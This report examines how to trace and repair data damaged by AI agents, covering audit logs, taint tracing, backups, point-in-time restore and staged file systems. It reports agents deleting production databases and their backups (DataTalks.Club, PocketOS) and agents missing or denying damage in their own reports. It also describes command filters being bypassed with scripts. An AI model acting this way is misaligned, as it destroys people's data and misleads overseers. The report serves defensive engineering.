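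Rules for medical records are older and in some ways stricter. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that the Food and Drug Administration requires, such as those from drug manufacturing and many clinical trials. It calls for a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier information, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record. The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and insurers to have a way to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic health information, but lets them decide the details.

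None of these rules was written for today's agents, and a company could comply with Part 11 without keeping the agent's prompt or the data it read.

### Storage costs and privacy

Storage is a weak reason for a small company not to keep these records, but a stronger one for a large company. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes. If each of the shop's 400 merges needed ten records, they would take up about 2 megabytes in total. A company with a million agent runs a day and a thousand records per run would add about half a terabyte daily, not counting the content the records refer to.

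That content can be much larger. An agent often resends its whole working text to the model with each call. At 100,000 tokens a call, a thousand calls would come to roughly 400 megabytes of text, most of it repeated. The harness can avoid the repetition by storing each piece once and referring to it by its hash. Screenshots are harder to store compactly. An agent that works through a screen may need hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes per thousand records, and nobody can retrieve an old screen once it has changed.

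Deleting logs early saves space but can remove the evidence needed to investigate a failure. In Wu's study, one failure went unnoticed for 60 days, so a company that kept logs for only 30 days would have had no record of how it began. A developer discovered from a bill that an agent had chosen an expensive database, and even six months of logs would barely have reached back to that choice. Companies could keep the small records for years and the bulky content for less time, although they would lose some of the evidence of what an agent had read.

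Privacy is the more serious objection. A log with old values, prompts and query results duplicates customer data, often with weaker protection than the original database. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* recommends restricting access to traces, limiting how long companies keep them, and removing sensitive details. It also advises against storing a model's private reasoning or unrestricted copies of the data.

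Replacing customer numbers with ordinary hashes would give little protection. The shop has only 10,000 customers, so anyone with the log could hash every customer number and look for matches. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes, which also depend on a secret key, and keeping the full text in a separate encrypted store. If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, it can then erase the text from the store and leave the keyed hash in the chain, so the remaining records still pass their checks.

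However, a keyed hash can only confirm that a particular address is the one the agent overwrote. The shop cannot recover an unknown address from it. To undo a bad write, the shop has to keep the customer's old address somewhere, at least for as long as it might take to discover the mistake.

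## Tracing a wrong write and repairing only what it affected

Suppose the shop has found its 12 wrong merges and still has the old values. It can move order 88 back to customer 7315 and restore her deleted row, but that won't correct the credit limits, statements and order approvals that relied on the merged records. Restoring the whole database to its state on the night before the merge would correct them, but it would also erase 6,000 good orders. The shop can avoid that loss by working out which later changes depended on the wrong merges and repairing only those.

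### Following the damage through the log

The database researchers Ammann, Jajodia and Liu devised a method for tracing and repairing only the affected data after an intruder has tampered with a database. *ODAM*, by Luenam and Liu, describes a version for commercial databases. It starts with a list of known bad transactions, then repairs the damage they did and any damage that legitimate transactions spread by using the corrupted data. The method works equally well for an agent's mistakes, because it doesn't depend on why a transaction was bad.

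The method needs a log that lists, in order, what each transaction read and wrote. Let *R*(*T*) be the values that transaction *T* read, *W*(*T*) the values it wrote, and *D* the set of damaged values, which is empty at first. A program goes through the log once, from the first bad transaction to the present, and applies two rules:

- If *T* is on the bad list, or *R*(*T*) and *D* have any value in common, mark *T* and add *W*(*T*) to *D*.
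- Otherwise, remove *W*(*T*) from *D*.

The second rule keeps the damage from spreading forever. If a transaction that used no damaged data overwrites a damaged value, the new value is sound. Raising a wrong credit limit by $50, however, leaves it wrong, because the program calculates the new limit from the old one.

Here is part of the shop's log for one wrong merge, from the merge to the following afternoon.

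| Step | Reads | Writes | Effect on *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent merges 7315 into 1042 | Both customer rows | Order 88's customer number, row 7315 | Adds both |
| 2. The nightly job sets 1042's credit limit to $400 | 1042's orders | The limit | Adds the limit |
| 3. The nightly job emails 1042's statement | 1042's orders | The statement | Adds the statement |
| 4. The shop approves order A, for $300 | The limit | Order A | Adds order A |
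| 5. The manager sets the limit to $500 after seeing a bank reference | The bank reference | The limit | Removes the limit |
| 6. The shop approves order B | The limit | Order B | None |
| 7. Customer 2200 changes her address | Her own row | Her own row | None |

The program marks steps 1 to 4. Order B is safe because the manager had replaced the wrong limit by then. If the nightly job ran again before anyone repaired order 88, it would put the wrong limit back in *D*.

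Next, the shop undoes the marked steps, starting with the latest. The order matters when several marked steps changed the same value. If two bad nightly runs raised a limit from $250 to $400 and then to $420, undoing the second and then the first returns it to $250. The shop leaves 1042's limit at $500, because that value is no longer in *D*.

Finally, the shop redoes the marked steps that were legitimate, in their original order. It skips the merge but recalculates the limit, prepares a new statement and reconsiders order A. Suppose the limit based on 1042's own orders would have been $250 that night. The shop would then have refused order A, which was for $300, but would approve it under today's limit of $500. The shop therefore has to specify which limit to use in the redo. Using the limit from that night is the strict choice, but it would cancel an order that the customer may already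 have received. Tracing can show that the approval needs review, but someone at the shop has to decide what to do about it.

### Dependencies that are easy to miss

The other Maria Garcia places an order the day after the merge. The shop's program searches for her account, finds only 1042 and records the order there. The program relied on the absence of row 7315, which the merge had deleted, but it read no row that the merge changed. If the log lists only the rows that each search returned, the tracing program will treat her order as sound. The log must also record what the program searched for, so that the tracing program can tell that row 7315 would have matched.

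A transaction can also be wrong because it wrote nothing. Suppose another wrong merge gave a customer a stranger's unpaid bill, and the shop refused the customer's next order. There is no order to undo, but redoing the check would show that the shop should have accepted the order, so the log needs to include refusals.

The trace also depends on the list it starts from. If a reviewer has found only 9 of the 12 wrong merges, the program will treat the other 3 as good. The redo will then calculate new credit limits from the same mixed-up orders.

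How finely the log divides the data matters most. The count below covers credit limits the program would mark after three nightly runs.

| What the log records | Credit limits marked |
|---|---|
| Each merge and each customer's orders separately | 36 |
| All 400 merges as one transaction, each customer's orders separately | 1,200 |
| Only which tables each job read and wrote | 28,800 |

In the last case, the nightly job reads a damaged orders table and writes every customer's limit, so the program marks all 9,600 limits each night. The trace includes every affected limit, but it narrows the search no more than knowing that something went wrong on the night of the merge.

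### Rerunning only what changed

Even with a detailed log, tracing marks some results unnecessarily, because using a damaged value does not always make the result wrong. A program that counts the day's orders reads order 88, but the count doesn't depend on who placed it. Tracing still marks the count and everything that used it.

Retro, a 2010 system for Linux computers, avoids this by checking whether a repair would change each later step's inputs. Kim, Wang and colleagues designed it to repair a computer after a break-in, and describe it in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*. Retro logs what every program reads and writes, and regularly saves copies of the files. Once an administrator identifies the bad action, Retro restores the files that the action changed and checks each later step that used them. If the step's inputs are the same as before, Retro leaves it alone. If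 they differ, Retro reruns the step with the repaired inputs, and if the output changes, it checks the steps that used that output.

Retro also divides large items into smaller ones. For example, a login program reads the whole password file but depends on only one user's entry. Retro can rerun just the lookup of that entry and, if the result is the same, skip rerunning the rest of the login.

In one recorded attack, an intruder changed the administrator's password. These comparisons reduced Retro's repair from 430 processes (running programs) and 274 files to one process and four files. But they didn't help when an attacker replaced the login program. Retro had to deal with 530 processes and 303 files either way, because every later login had used the bad program. An error in a tool that all of a company's agents share would require a similarly large repair.

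Retro repaired the damage in all ten test scenarios and kept the legitimate changes. Kim and colleagues report in their summary that six scenarios needed no help from a person, but their case-by-case results show only five. In the scenario most like the shop's, an attacker changed some database records, and a user then ran a script that updated other records. Retro restored the database file and reran the script without help. These were staged tests with little other activity on the computer, so they are better evidence that the method works than of how often it would need help in a busy company.

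An earlier system called Taser spread marks without comparing values. It had four settings, each ignoring more kinds of dependency than the one before. The table counts its results on the six of the ten scenarios that came from Taser's own tests.

| Dependencies Taser followed | Undid legitimate work | Missed part of the attack | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All except signals and messages between programs | 5 | 0 | 1 |
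| Also ignoring file names and attributes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Also ignoring file contents | 0 | 4 | 2 |

No setting was right in more than three of the six scenarios. Ignoring more dependencies mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. Retro got all six right because it also used the actual values before and after the repair. The comparison comes from Retro's own designers, but one would expect the same pattern from any method that must decide in advance which dependencies count.

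All this logging slows the computer and fills its disks. Retro slowed a computer running a website for submitting conference papers by 35% under traffic like that just before a deadline, and produced about 4 gigabytes of logs a day. For programs that read and write constantly, the slowdown was 89% to 127%, with 100 to 150 gigabytes of logs a day. Giving Retro a spare processor core removed almost all of the slowdown for the website. Disks are much cheaper now, but storage still limits how far back a repair can reach. To repair an error that went unnoticed for 60 days, as one did in Wu's study, the website would need 240 gigabytes of logs and the busiest computers about 9 terabytes.

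Repairs were fast, and the time they took depended mostly on how much the attack had affected. Undoing one small attack took 0.3 seconds when the log contained little else, and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times larger.

Rerunning a legitimate step can assign a different ID number than the original run did. In one test, an attacker added a user account, and the administrator later added another for a real user, Alice. With the attacker's account gone, rerunning the administrator's command would have given Alice a different user number, and Retro would then have had to rerun everything she did. Kim and colleagues changed the command so that it first tries the original number. The shop would need a similar rule for customer and order numbers, because they may already be on invoices.

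### Correcting the cause instead of the writes

Retro needs someone to identify the bad action, but Warp, a related system for websites that store their data in a database, can start from a corrected program. *Intrusion Recovery for Database-backed Web Applications*, by Chandra, Kim and colleagues, describes how Warp rolls back parts of the database to a version from before the attack and replays the legitimate actions that followed. An administrator can also apply a security fix retroactively, which repairs the effects of attacks that nobody has tracked down or even detected.

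This could help a shop that knows why some of its merges went wrong but not which ones. If the agent wrote a script that matched customers by name, the shop could change the script to also require a matching email or payment card, and rerun it on the old data. The merges that no longer happen may be wrong, but the stricter rule will also reject some correct ones, so someone should check them before undoing anything. The shop can't do this if the agent decided each merge itself, because there is no script to change.

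Damage can also spread beyond the shop's own computers. If the shop sends its credit limits to a company that offers installment payments, repairing the shop's database won't change that company's copy. In *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services*, Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich present Aire, a system that passes repairs from one web service to the next, even when some servers are temporarily unavailable. Every service involved has to take part, which a shop can arrange more easily for its own systems than for another company's.

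### Rewind, repair, replay

Repair is also possible without tracing. *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, by Brown and Patterson, proposes returning the whole system to a time before the error, fixing the cause, and then repeating every user request made since. Suppose an administrator installs a faulty filter on Monday that deletes real emails, and notices on Wednesday. The administrator takes the mail server back to Monday, removes the filter, and has the server process the two days of incoming mail and user commands again.

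This approach needs a log of what users requested but no record of which step read which value, so it can't miss a dependency. However, it repeats all the work, including the great majority that the error didn't affect. The shop would have to process 6,000 orders again to repair the effects of 12 merges.

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built the approach into an email server. The logging slowed the server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of logs. This overhead is much lower than Retro's, partly because an email server has a small set of commands to record. Recording only those commands also limits what the server can repair. Kim and colleagues point out that it can't undo changes that someone made another way, such as by logging in to the computer directly, or changes that spread across several applications.

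Replaying can also contradict what people have already seen. On Tuesday, a user may have read and answered a message that the repaired server would have blocked. The email server tracks such differences and compensates for the ones that users can see. Retro similarly emails users the difference between what a program showed them and what it would have shown after the repair. The shop could do the same with its statements.

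### Why agents are harder to trace

Tracing depends on knowing what each step used, which is hard to establish for an agent. Its reads are often not logged, and the larger difficulty is that even a complete log would not show which of those reads a step used.

Everything an agent reads during a task goes into its context, the text that the model works from. The model generates each tool call from the whole context, and the result goes into the context too. Under the tracing rules, the context is therefore a value that every step both reads and writes. Once a wrong value enters it, the program must mark every later step in the session. The second rule never applies, because no step replaces the context with an independent value.

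The marks can therefore cover most of a session. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the 88 runs where they could measure when the error entered, it typically did so 18% of the way through. In a session of 200 steps, a trace from that point would mark about 160 later steps, though the wrong value may have influenced only a few of them.

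An investigator can narrow this down by searching later tool calls for the wrong value. The search would find an email into which the agent copied the wrong credit limit. It would miss a discount the agent offered because the high limit made the customer seem important, since the offer doesn't mention the limit.

In 85 of the 95 runs, the error spread beyond the part of the system where it began. Typically, one agent formed a wrong belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. A trace that stops at the end of the first agent's log will miss the second agent's writes, so the log has to record each message between agents as a write by the sender and a read by the receiver.

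Redoing an agent's work is less reliable than redoing a program's. Ordinary systems can recognize a repeated request by its key, but an agent's model writes a new request each time. Wang and colleagues note that a retry may differ in content and form, and the original key may not match. If the shop reran its agent on all 400 pairs of customers, the agent might avoid the 12 wrong merges but make different ones. It would be safer to keep the recorded decisions wherever the agent's inputs were sound, as Retro does with unchanged steps, and ask the agent or a person to redo only the rest.

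A rerun can also repeat the original error. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restarted agent would have had the same fault. None of the agents' own attempts at recovery fully removed the wrong information, and only four removed part of it. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

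A language model, Claude, read the runs and assigned the labels behind these counts. In the runs that also had a human label for where the error began, Claude's label was within one step of it 59% of the time, though the two labels had slightly different definitions. Nobody reran the agents to test what a restore would have done. The tasks were mostly research questions and programming, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The study therefore provides evidence about how agents handle their own wrong beliefs, but little about how to repair a company's records.

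### When the error is in the agent's memory

Many agents keep notes that outlast the context. If the shop's agent notes that "1042 and 7315 are the same person", it may act on the note weeks later in a job that has nothing to do with merging. Even if the shop repairs every row in its database, the agent could then use the note to put the error back.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Lose the Thread*, studied how agents handle false notes. Their agent answers research questions by searching the web. It has one tool for saving its plan and the facts it has verified, and another for clearing its context. After clearing, it continues with only its instructions, the question and the saved notes. The researchers took runs that had otherwise succeeded, changed a note by hand and checked whether the agent noticed.

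The result depended on when they made the change. If they altered the plan just after the agent wrote it, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had not yet gathered any evidence to contradict it. The agent often noticed when they altered a fact several steps after it was saved, because its context still held the search results supporting the original. It never recovered when they altered a fact it had saved before clearing its context.

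Zhu and colleagues report their results qualitatively, without the number of trials or the share of false notes that the agent caught, so "often" could cover a wide range. They also overstate the problem when they call the last kind of error undetectable in principle. The agent could still search the web and might have found the right fact again, but it had no reason to look because it was instructed to treat saved facts as established.

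Clearing the context has advantages, so companies are unlikely to give it up. For one small model, adding the two tools cut the text it had to process by 71% without lowering its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest saving a pointer to the evidence with each fact, so the agent could recheck the fact after a reset. Such pointers would also help with tracing. If the note about Maria Garcia pointed to the merge, anyone undoing the merge could find the note and delete it.

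Few agent systems offer this kind of repair. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 had any mechanism for rolling back, and none reported how often recovery from corrupted information succeeded or what resources it took.

The count of 27 also overstates how much agents can undo, because it combines three abilities: restoring a stored fact, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The last is the rarest. Ding and colleagues searched specifically for work on rollback and related topics, so the low count probably isn't due to a lack of searching. They don't claim their collection is complete, though, and they may have missed relevant work that uses other terms. They also found that systems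 that correct a stored fact rarely recheck the summaries and learned procedures based on it, a step that tracing would add.

### Marking too much or too little

When the tracing program can't tell whether a value is damaged, the better guess depends on what happens to marked values. Credit limits are easy to recalculate. The shop could repair the 12 merges and recalculate all 9,600 limits, and every limit that was already right would stay the same, except for the few that a manager had set by hand. Marking a thousand limits unnecessarily would take some extra computer time.

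Undoing a customer's order or an agent's decision is different, because no program can reproduce it exactly. An unnecessary mark can destroy good work, as when Taser rolled back files that the attack had not affected. A missed mark also does harm, because the wrong value stays in the data and later jobs will use it. The shop should therefore mark too much rather than too little when it decides what to check, and compare old and new values before it undoes anything.

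Once the shop has recalculated the limits for each of the three nights, it can compare them with the limits it used and list the orders it would have decided differently. A person needs to decide those orders, as well as the 15 or so that could belong to either of two customers. The rest of the 6,000 can stay as they are.

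## Restoring data from backups and snapshots

To undo its wrong merges, the shop needs the old customer rows and the old customer numbers on the orders. If no log has them, the shop has to get them from a backup. Backups work well when someone deletes a whole table, but they are harder to use when a few wrong values have been mixed in with good ones for weeks.

### Replaying a log up to the mistake

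A snapshot can return data only to the moment it was taken. PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* describes point-in-time restore, which can also reach any later moment. The database logs every change to its data files so that it can recover from crashes. The owner saves a copy of the files, called a base backup, and keeps saving the log from then on. To restore, the owner loads the base backup and has the database replay the logged changes up to a chosen time.

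Suppose the shop makes a base backup at 2:00 on Tuesday morning, and the agent merges the customers between 3:00 and 3:20 that afternoon. The shop can load the backup and replay the log up to 2:59 p.m. The restored database has the roughly 1,100 orders that came in after the backup and none of the merges.

The shop has to choose the stopping time, because by default the database replays the log to its end, which would repeat the merges. Fercot (2023) describes this default in *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets* and suggests finding the right point with pg_waldump, a program that displays the log's entries.

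Stopping the replay at a chosen time can't remove the 12 wrong merges and keep all 388 right ones, because the agent made them all in one run. Stopping before the first wrong merge also drops every right merge after it. PostgreSQL can't skip the merges and replay Tuesday's later orders either, because the later log entries describe changes to files that already contain the merges.

Replay also needs an unbroken series of log files since the base backup. The owner supplies a command that copies each finished file to the archive. Once the command reports success, PostgreSQL deletes or reuses the original without checking that the copy exists. If a faulty command reports success even when a copy fails, the archived log will have a gap, and the owner might not find out until a restore fails.

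Point-in-time restore also helps find damage. A state diff needs a copy from just before the agent's work, which many companies won't have saved. The shop could create one afterward by restoring to 2:59 p.m. on one spare server and to 3:20 p.m. on another. Comparing the two, even as late as Friday, would show the 400 merges and about 28 new orders.

### Keeping copies longer than mistakes stay hidden

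Every backup made after the merge contains the merge. The shop therefore needs a base backup from before the mistake, and it needs to have kept that backup until somebody noticed. If the shop makes a base backup every *k* days and deletes each one after *R* days, it can be sure of having an early enough copy only if the detection delay *D* satisfies

*D* ≤ *R* − *k*

If backups are made weekly and kept for 30 days, the oldest copy is always at least 23 days old. It can reach 30 days, but once it is deleted, the next one is only 23 days old. None of these copies would have helped with the failure in Wu's study that went unnoticed for 60 days.

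*Data Integrity*, a chapter from Google's handbook on running large services, describes a review of 19 data recovery efforts. The most challenging ones involved low-grade corruption or deletion that people discovered weeks to months after the faulty software went live. Google also reports that people notice most data integrity problems within 60 days, but this can only include problems that somebody noticed.

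Keeping every copy for a year would be expensive, so companies often keep fewer of the older ones. Google describes keeping snapshots made several hours apart for a few days, and cheaper copies made every two days for longer. The remaining copies still work fairly well for repairing silent corruption. To separate the records of two Maria Garcias six months after a merge, the shop mainly needs their old names, addresses and order numbers, and a copy from a few weeks before the merge would have most of them.

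A copy without a log misses anything that appeared and vanished between two copies. This happened at Google Music in 2012. A new program for removing deleted songs first ran on February 6, and on March 6 a user reported that some tracks no longer played. The program had wrongly removed about 600,000 tracks belonging to 21,000 users. Google found 436,223 of them on backup tapes, but the program had removed the other 161,000 or so before any backup included them. Most of those were store-bought or promotional songs, which Google could replace from the store's copies. For the rest, it instructed users' devices to upload the files again. The shop could similarly ask customers for a lost address, but not for a credit limit that only the shop had known.

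### What to do with 6,000 good orders

By the third day after the merge, the shop has taken 6,000 more orders. If it replaces its live database with the restored one, it has to put all of them back. Some of these orders came from people who opened accounts after Tuesday, so the shop must add their customer rows before their order rows. It must also copy over payments, stock levels and changes of address.

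The shop would do better to leave the live database running, restore the old copy on a separate server, and copy back only the 12 deleted customer rows and the old customer numbers on those customers' orders. It needs the separate server because this method can only restore a whole PostgreSQL server, not a single table. The shop can then trace and repair whatever relied on the wrong merges.

Replacing the live database with a backup means reapplying every good change made since the mistake, so the work grows with the number of those changes. If only the damaged values are copied back, the work depends on how many bad changes there were. A full restore is the obvious choice after an agent deletes everything, because there is almost nothing good to preserve. Silent corruption usually involves a few bad changes and thousands of good ones, so copying old values back is usually less work. A full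 restore also takes more work the longer the corruption goes unrepaired, as more good orders come in.

### The same mistakes with and without a backup

Kaya and colleagues tested how much data agents' mistakes destroy and how much of it each database can recover. They publicly registered their plan on October 8, 2026, before running the main experiment. In the first part, a script with no AI model made 22 predefined mistakes, such as dropping a table, updating every row, or running a test-data cleanup on live data. The script then tried to recover the data using only the database's own tools. The table counts the mistakes that permanently destroyed or altered protected rows, excluding any that did not apply to a given database.

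| Database | Permanent loss, no backup | Permanent loss, with backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MySQL | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 mistakes | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 mistakes | None |

Without preparation, none of the four database systems could undo a mistake once the transaction was committed. On PostgreSQL, the four mistakes that did no lasting harm were two that changed only users' permissions and two inside transactions that the script then rolled back. One of the rolled-back mistakes, dropping a table, accounts for the extra loss on MySQL and MariaDB. Both commit any open transaction before dropping a table, so rolling back afterward does not restore it.

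The backups followed the minimum setup in each maker's documentation. PostgreSQL had a base backup and an archived log, MySQL and MariaDB had an exported copy and a log, and SQLite had a copy of its file. The restores recovered all the protected rows. On MySQL and MariaDB, the only remaining error was an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created, which the restore didn't remove because the exported copy held no user accounts.

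This is good evidence that the documented procedures work, and Kaya and colleagues ask readers to treat it as no more than that. They made each backup just after loading the data, and no legitimate changes followed before the mistake, so the restore had no good changes to lose. No backup had time to expire either. The test therefore avoided both difficulties that silent corruption creates. A real shop that kept only a copy of its SQLite file would lose every order placed since that copy.

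The results without a backup may also understate how much MySQL can recover. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the data with logging off and cleared the log before each test. A server with its whole history in the log could have recovered more.

### Live agents on nine databases

In the second part, agents did the damage themselves. Each agent got an ordinary request with a hidden danger, such as freeing disk space, clearing out test data or fixing a report that kept failing. Four small models each did 12 tasks in three wordings, with three runs per wording, for a total of 432 runs per database. The databases had default settings and no backup, so lost data could be recovered only with their built-in features.

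| Database | Runs that lost protected rows | Runs with permanent loss | Permanent loss, ignoring the backup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ClickHouse | 15.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| MongoDB | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| OpenSearch | 10.9% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| Kafka | 11.3% | 11.3% | 3.2% |
| Valkey | 13.2% | 13.2% | 11.1% |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7% | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| MySQL | 15.3% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
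| SQLite | 15.5% | 15.5% | 6.3% |

Agents did about as much initial damage on Cassandra as on PostgreSQL, but Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, during which one command restores it, but its documentation describes no way to undo emptying a table or deleting individual rows. In the researchers' Valkey setup, the command that wipes every database also immediately saved an empty snapshot, replacing the copy that might have helped recover the data.

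These safeguards would do little for the shop. A merge only changes or deletes individual rows, and Cassandra takes no snapshot before either operation. Across the experiment, including runs where agents had fewer permissions, Cassandra's snapshots undid 82 of 83 losses, and the one they missed came from an update. ClickHouse's recovery window would have closed eight minutes after the mistake, about three days before the customer called, whereas the researchers tried the recovery within seconds.

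Most of the 392 permanent losses came from deletions, with 272 caused by requests to tidy up the database and to free disk space. A request to raise the totals of certain customers' orders by 10%, where a mistake would usually leave wrong numbers, caused only 12. The experiment is therefore much more informative about deleted tables than about wrong values.

In 215 of the 392 cases, the agent destroyed a backup copy of the orders table but not the original. In most of these runs, the agent had been asked to remove everything except five named tables. The backup was not one of the five, so the agent was following the instruction. In the rest, the agent dropped the backup because it was an easy way to free space. Without these cases, Valkey had the highest loss, partly because the test put live data in the part of Valkey where every new connection starts. An agent that forgot to switch to the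 test data therefore wiped the live data.

The agents' own reports were a poor guide to what needed restoring. In at least 149 of the 739 runs that caused damage (20%), the agent left no usable account of it. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, nearly always because it had used up its 15 turns. Agents in a product with a higher limit would probably write more reports. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write (4%), they missed or denied the damage. The true number may be higher, since the researchers reread only the reports that their program had flagged. They advise operators to compare states instead of relying on the reports.

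The percentages in the table are less exact than they look. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and stronger models might make fewer or different mistakes. The 432 runs also repeat the same 12 tasks, and the three attempts at a task nearly always ended the same way. After accounting for this repetition, the range for MySQL is 7% to 25%, which is too wide to rank it against most of the other databases. Permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% depending on the model, and the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. The researchers added the recovery test for Cassandra and ClickHouse after seeing their first results, by repeating the agents' commands on fresh copies. The gap between Cassandra and the rest is still convincing because it follows from a documented feature.

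### Backups that an agent can delete

Two companies learned in 2026 that an agent could remove their backups along with their data.

The first was DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), describes how on February 26 Claude Code deleted two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud services and keeps a file listing the ones it manages. The file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing services and began creating duplicates. Grigorev asked the agent to delete the duplicates, then gave it an archive containing the old file. The agent unpacked the archive and told Terraform to remove everything listed in that file, which included the real database, network and servers.

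The automated snapshots disappeared too. The Amazon Web Services guide *Deleting a DB instance* explains that deleting a database also deletes its automated backups in the same region by default, though users can choose to keep them. Manual snapshots and backups copied to another region survive. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev took the blame and told Fortune that other people should learn from the mistakes and build in safeguards (Nolan 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*).

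In April, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, removed the database and its backups in a single call. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the deletion took about nine seconds and led to 30 hours of disruption.

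Accounts of the backups differ. Crane said they were on the same storage volume as the live data, so one deletion removed both, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway, the hosting company, says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, and that it also keeps separate copies offsite in case of fires and hardware failures. Railway recovered all the data, but under either account PocketOS could not get at a usable copy during the outage.

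Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the agent had used an older API that deleted data immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that API. The delay is long enough to recover a missing database, since customers notice the loss within minutes, but it may be too short for a missing backup, which nobody uses on an ordinary day.

Kaya and colleagues observe that in these two cases and the one at Replit, the data was recovered from a layer the agent could not reach. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, that layer was a copy the provider happened to hold, which is an unreliable safeguard. AWS says only that recovery might be possible for up to six days after a deletion. A company that discovered wrong values after two months, with its old backups already gone, would probably get no such help.

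The agent's access to backups matters more when corruption is silent, because the shop may need a backup that is months old. That backup has to survive every cleanup job that agents run in the meantime. It is safest in a separate account for which the agent has no password or key. Deletion protection is weaker because, as Grigorev notes, anyone with enough access can turn it off. A live replica on another server can't replace a backup, because it copies each wrong write within seconds.

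### Testing that a restore works

The backup may also be incomplete or unreadable. Google advises running full restores regularly and automatically, because only a full restore proves that the process works. Google had practiced restores before it had to recover Google Music data, but its storage contractor still left out 1,862 of the tapes, and 17 tapes were bad. The company had written spare data to other tapes in case some failed, and it recovered all 436,223 tracks within a week.

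Grigorev now runs such a test every night. An hour after the automated backup, a program builds a new database from it, counts the rows in one table, and then shuts the new database down but keeps it until the next night's copy is ready. This would reveal an empty or unreadable backup but not a wrong merge, because corrupted data restores normally and gives a plausible row count.

With little extra work, the shop could check its invariants on the nightly copy, where a slow check would not delay customers, and compare that copy with the previous night's before deleting the older one. If a merge job removed 400 customers, the shop would then see that they were missing the next morning. Someone would still have to check whether all 400 were duplicates, but the old rows would be only one day old, and the shop would have about 2,000 new orders to consider instead of 6,000.

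## Holding changes for review and reversing those already sent

Staging can keep a wrong merge out of the shop's live data altogether, whereas comparing each night's backup with the last would leave it there for up to a day. The agent works on a separate copy, and a person or program examines the state diff before the changes are committed, meaning applied to the live data. If the reviewer rejects the merges, the shop deletes the copy and has no credit limits, statements or orders to repair.

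Staging works well for changes to files and database rows. An email or a payment takes effect outside the organization's systems, so the organization needs to hold it back or find a way to make up for it afterward.

### Staged files

Zhong and colleagues studied how agents misuse files, then built YoloFS, a file system that stages every change an agent makes. The agent sees what looks like an ordinary disk, but its writes go to a separate store and the original files stay as they were. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed. The user can then commit the changes, which the agent cannot do itself, or discard them.

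YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent sees that a command deleted a file unexpectedly, it can return to the snapshot taken before the deletion and try another way.

Neither feature helps once an agent has read a password, because nobody can undo the reading. YoloFS therefore pauses a command that tries to open a file outside the permitted folders and asks the user whether to allow it. The answer can become a lasting rule for that file or folder, which applies whatever command the agent uses. Many agent products instead filter the text of commands, so an agent barred from using the usual delete command can still delete the file with a Python script.

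Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as running a formatter, also did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed the damage and undid it in 8, without being told to look for any. In one case, a code-checking tool had deleted two files, which the agent found odd for such a tool.

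In the other three cases, the agent mistook the damage for part of the task. A deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. An installer and a repair program each overwrote settings files, and the agent judged the new contents reasonable. All three changes stayed in staging, where a user could still reject them. But the test used a program in place of the user, so it can't show whether a person would have noticed what the agent missed.

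YoloFS did not hinder routine work. On 112 tasks, each a single file operation, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. Interruptions fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, which is about the rate for Codex without YoloFS. That count excludes the final review, which could take the user longer than all the interruptions combined. Reading and writing large files was at most 2% slower with YoloFS.

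### Database branches

A branch is a writable copy of a database that shares all unchanged data with the original. *Git4Data* (Gou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added branches to the MatrixOne database. MatrixOne never overwrites stored data, so a new branch needs only a list of the pieces it shares with the original. Branching a 100-gigabyte table took 0.2 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for a full copy. Comparing two versions that differed in 1,000 rows also took 0.2 seconds, compared with more than five minutes using an ordinary query.

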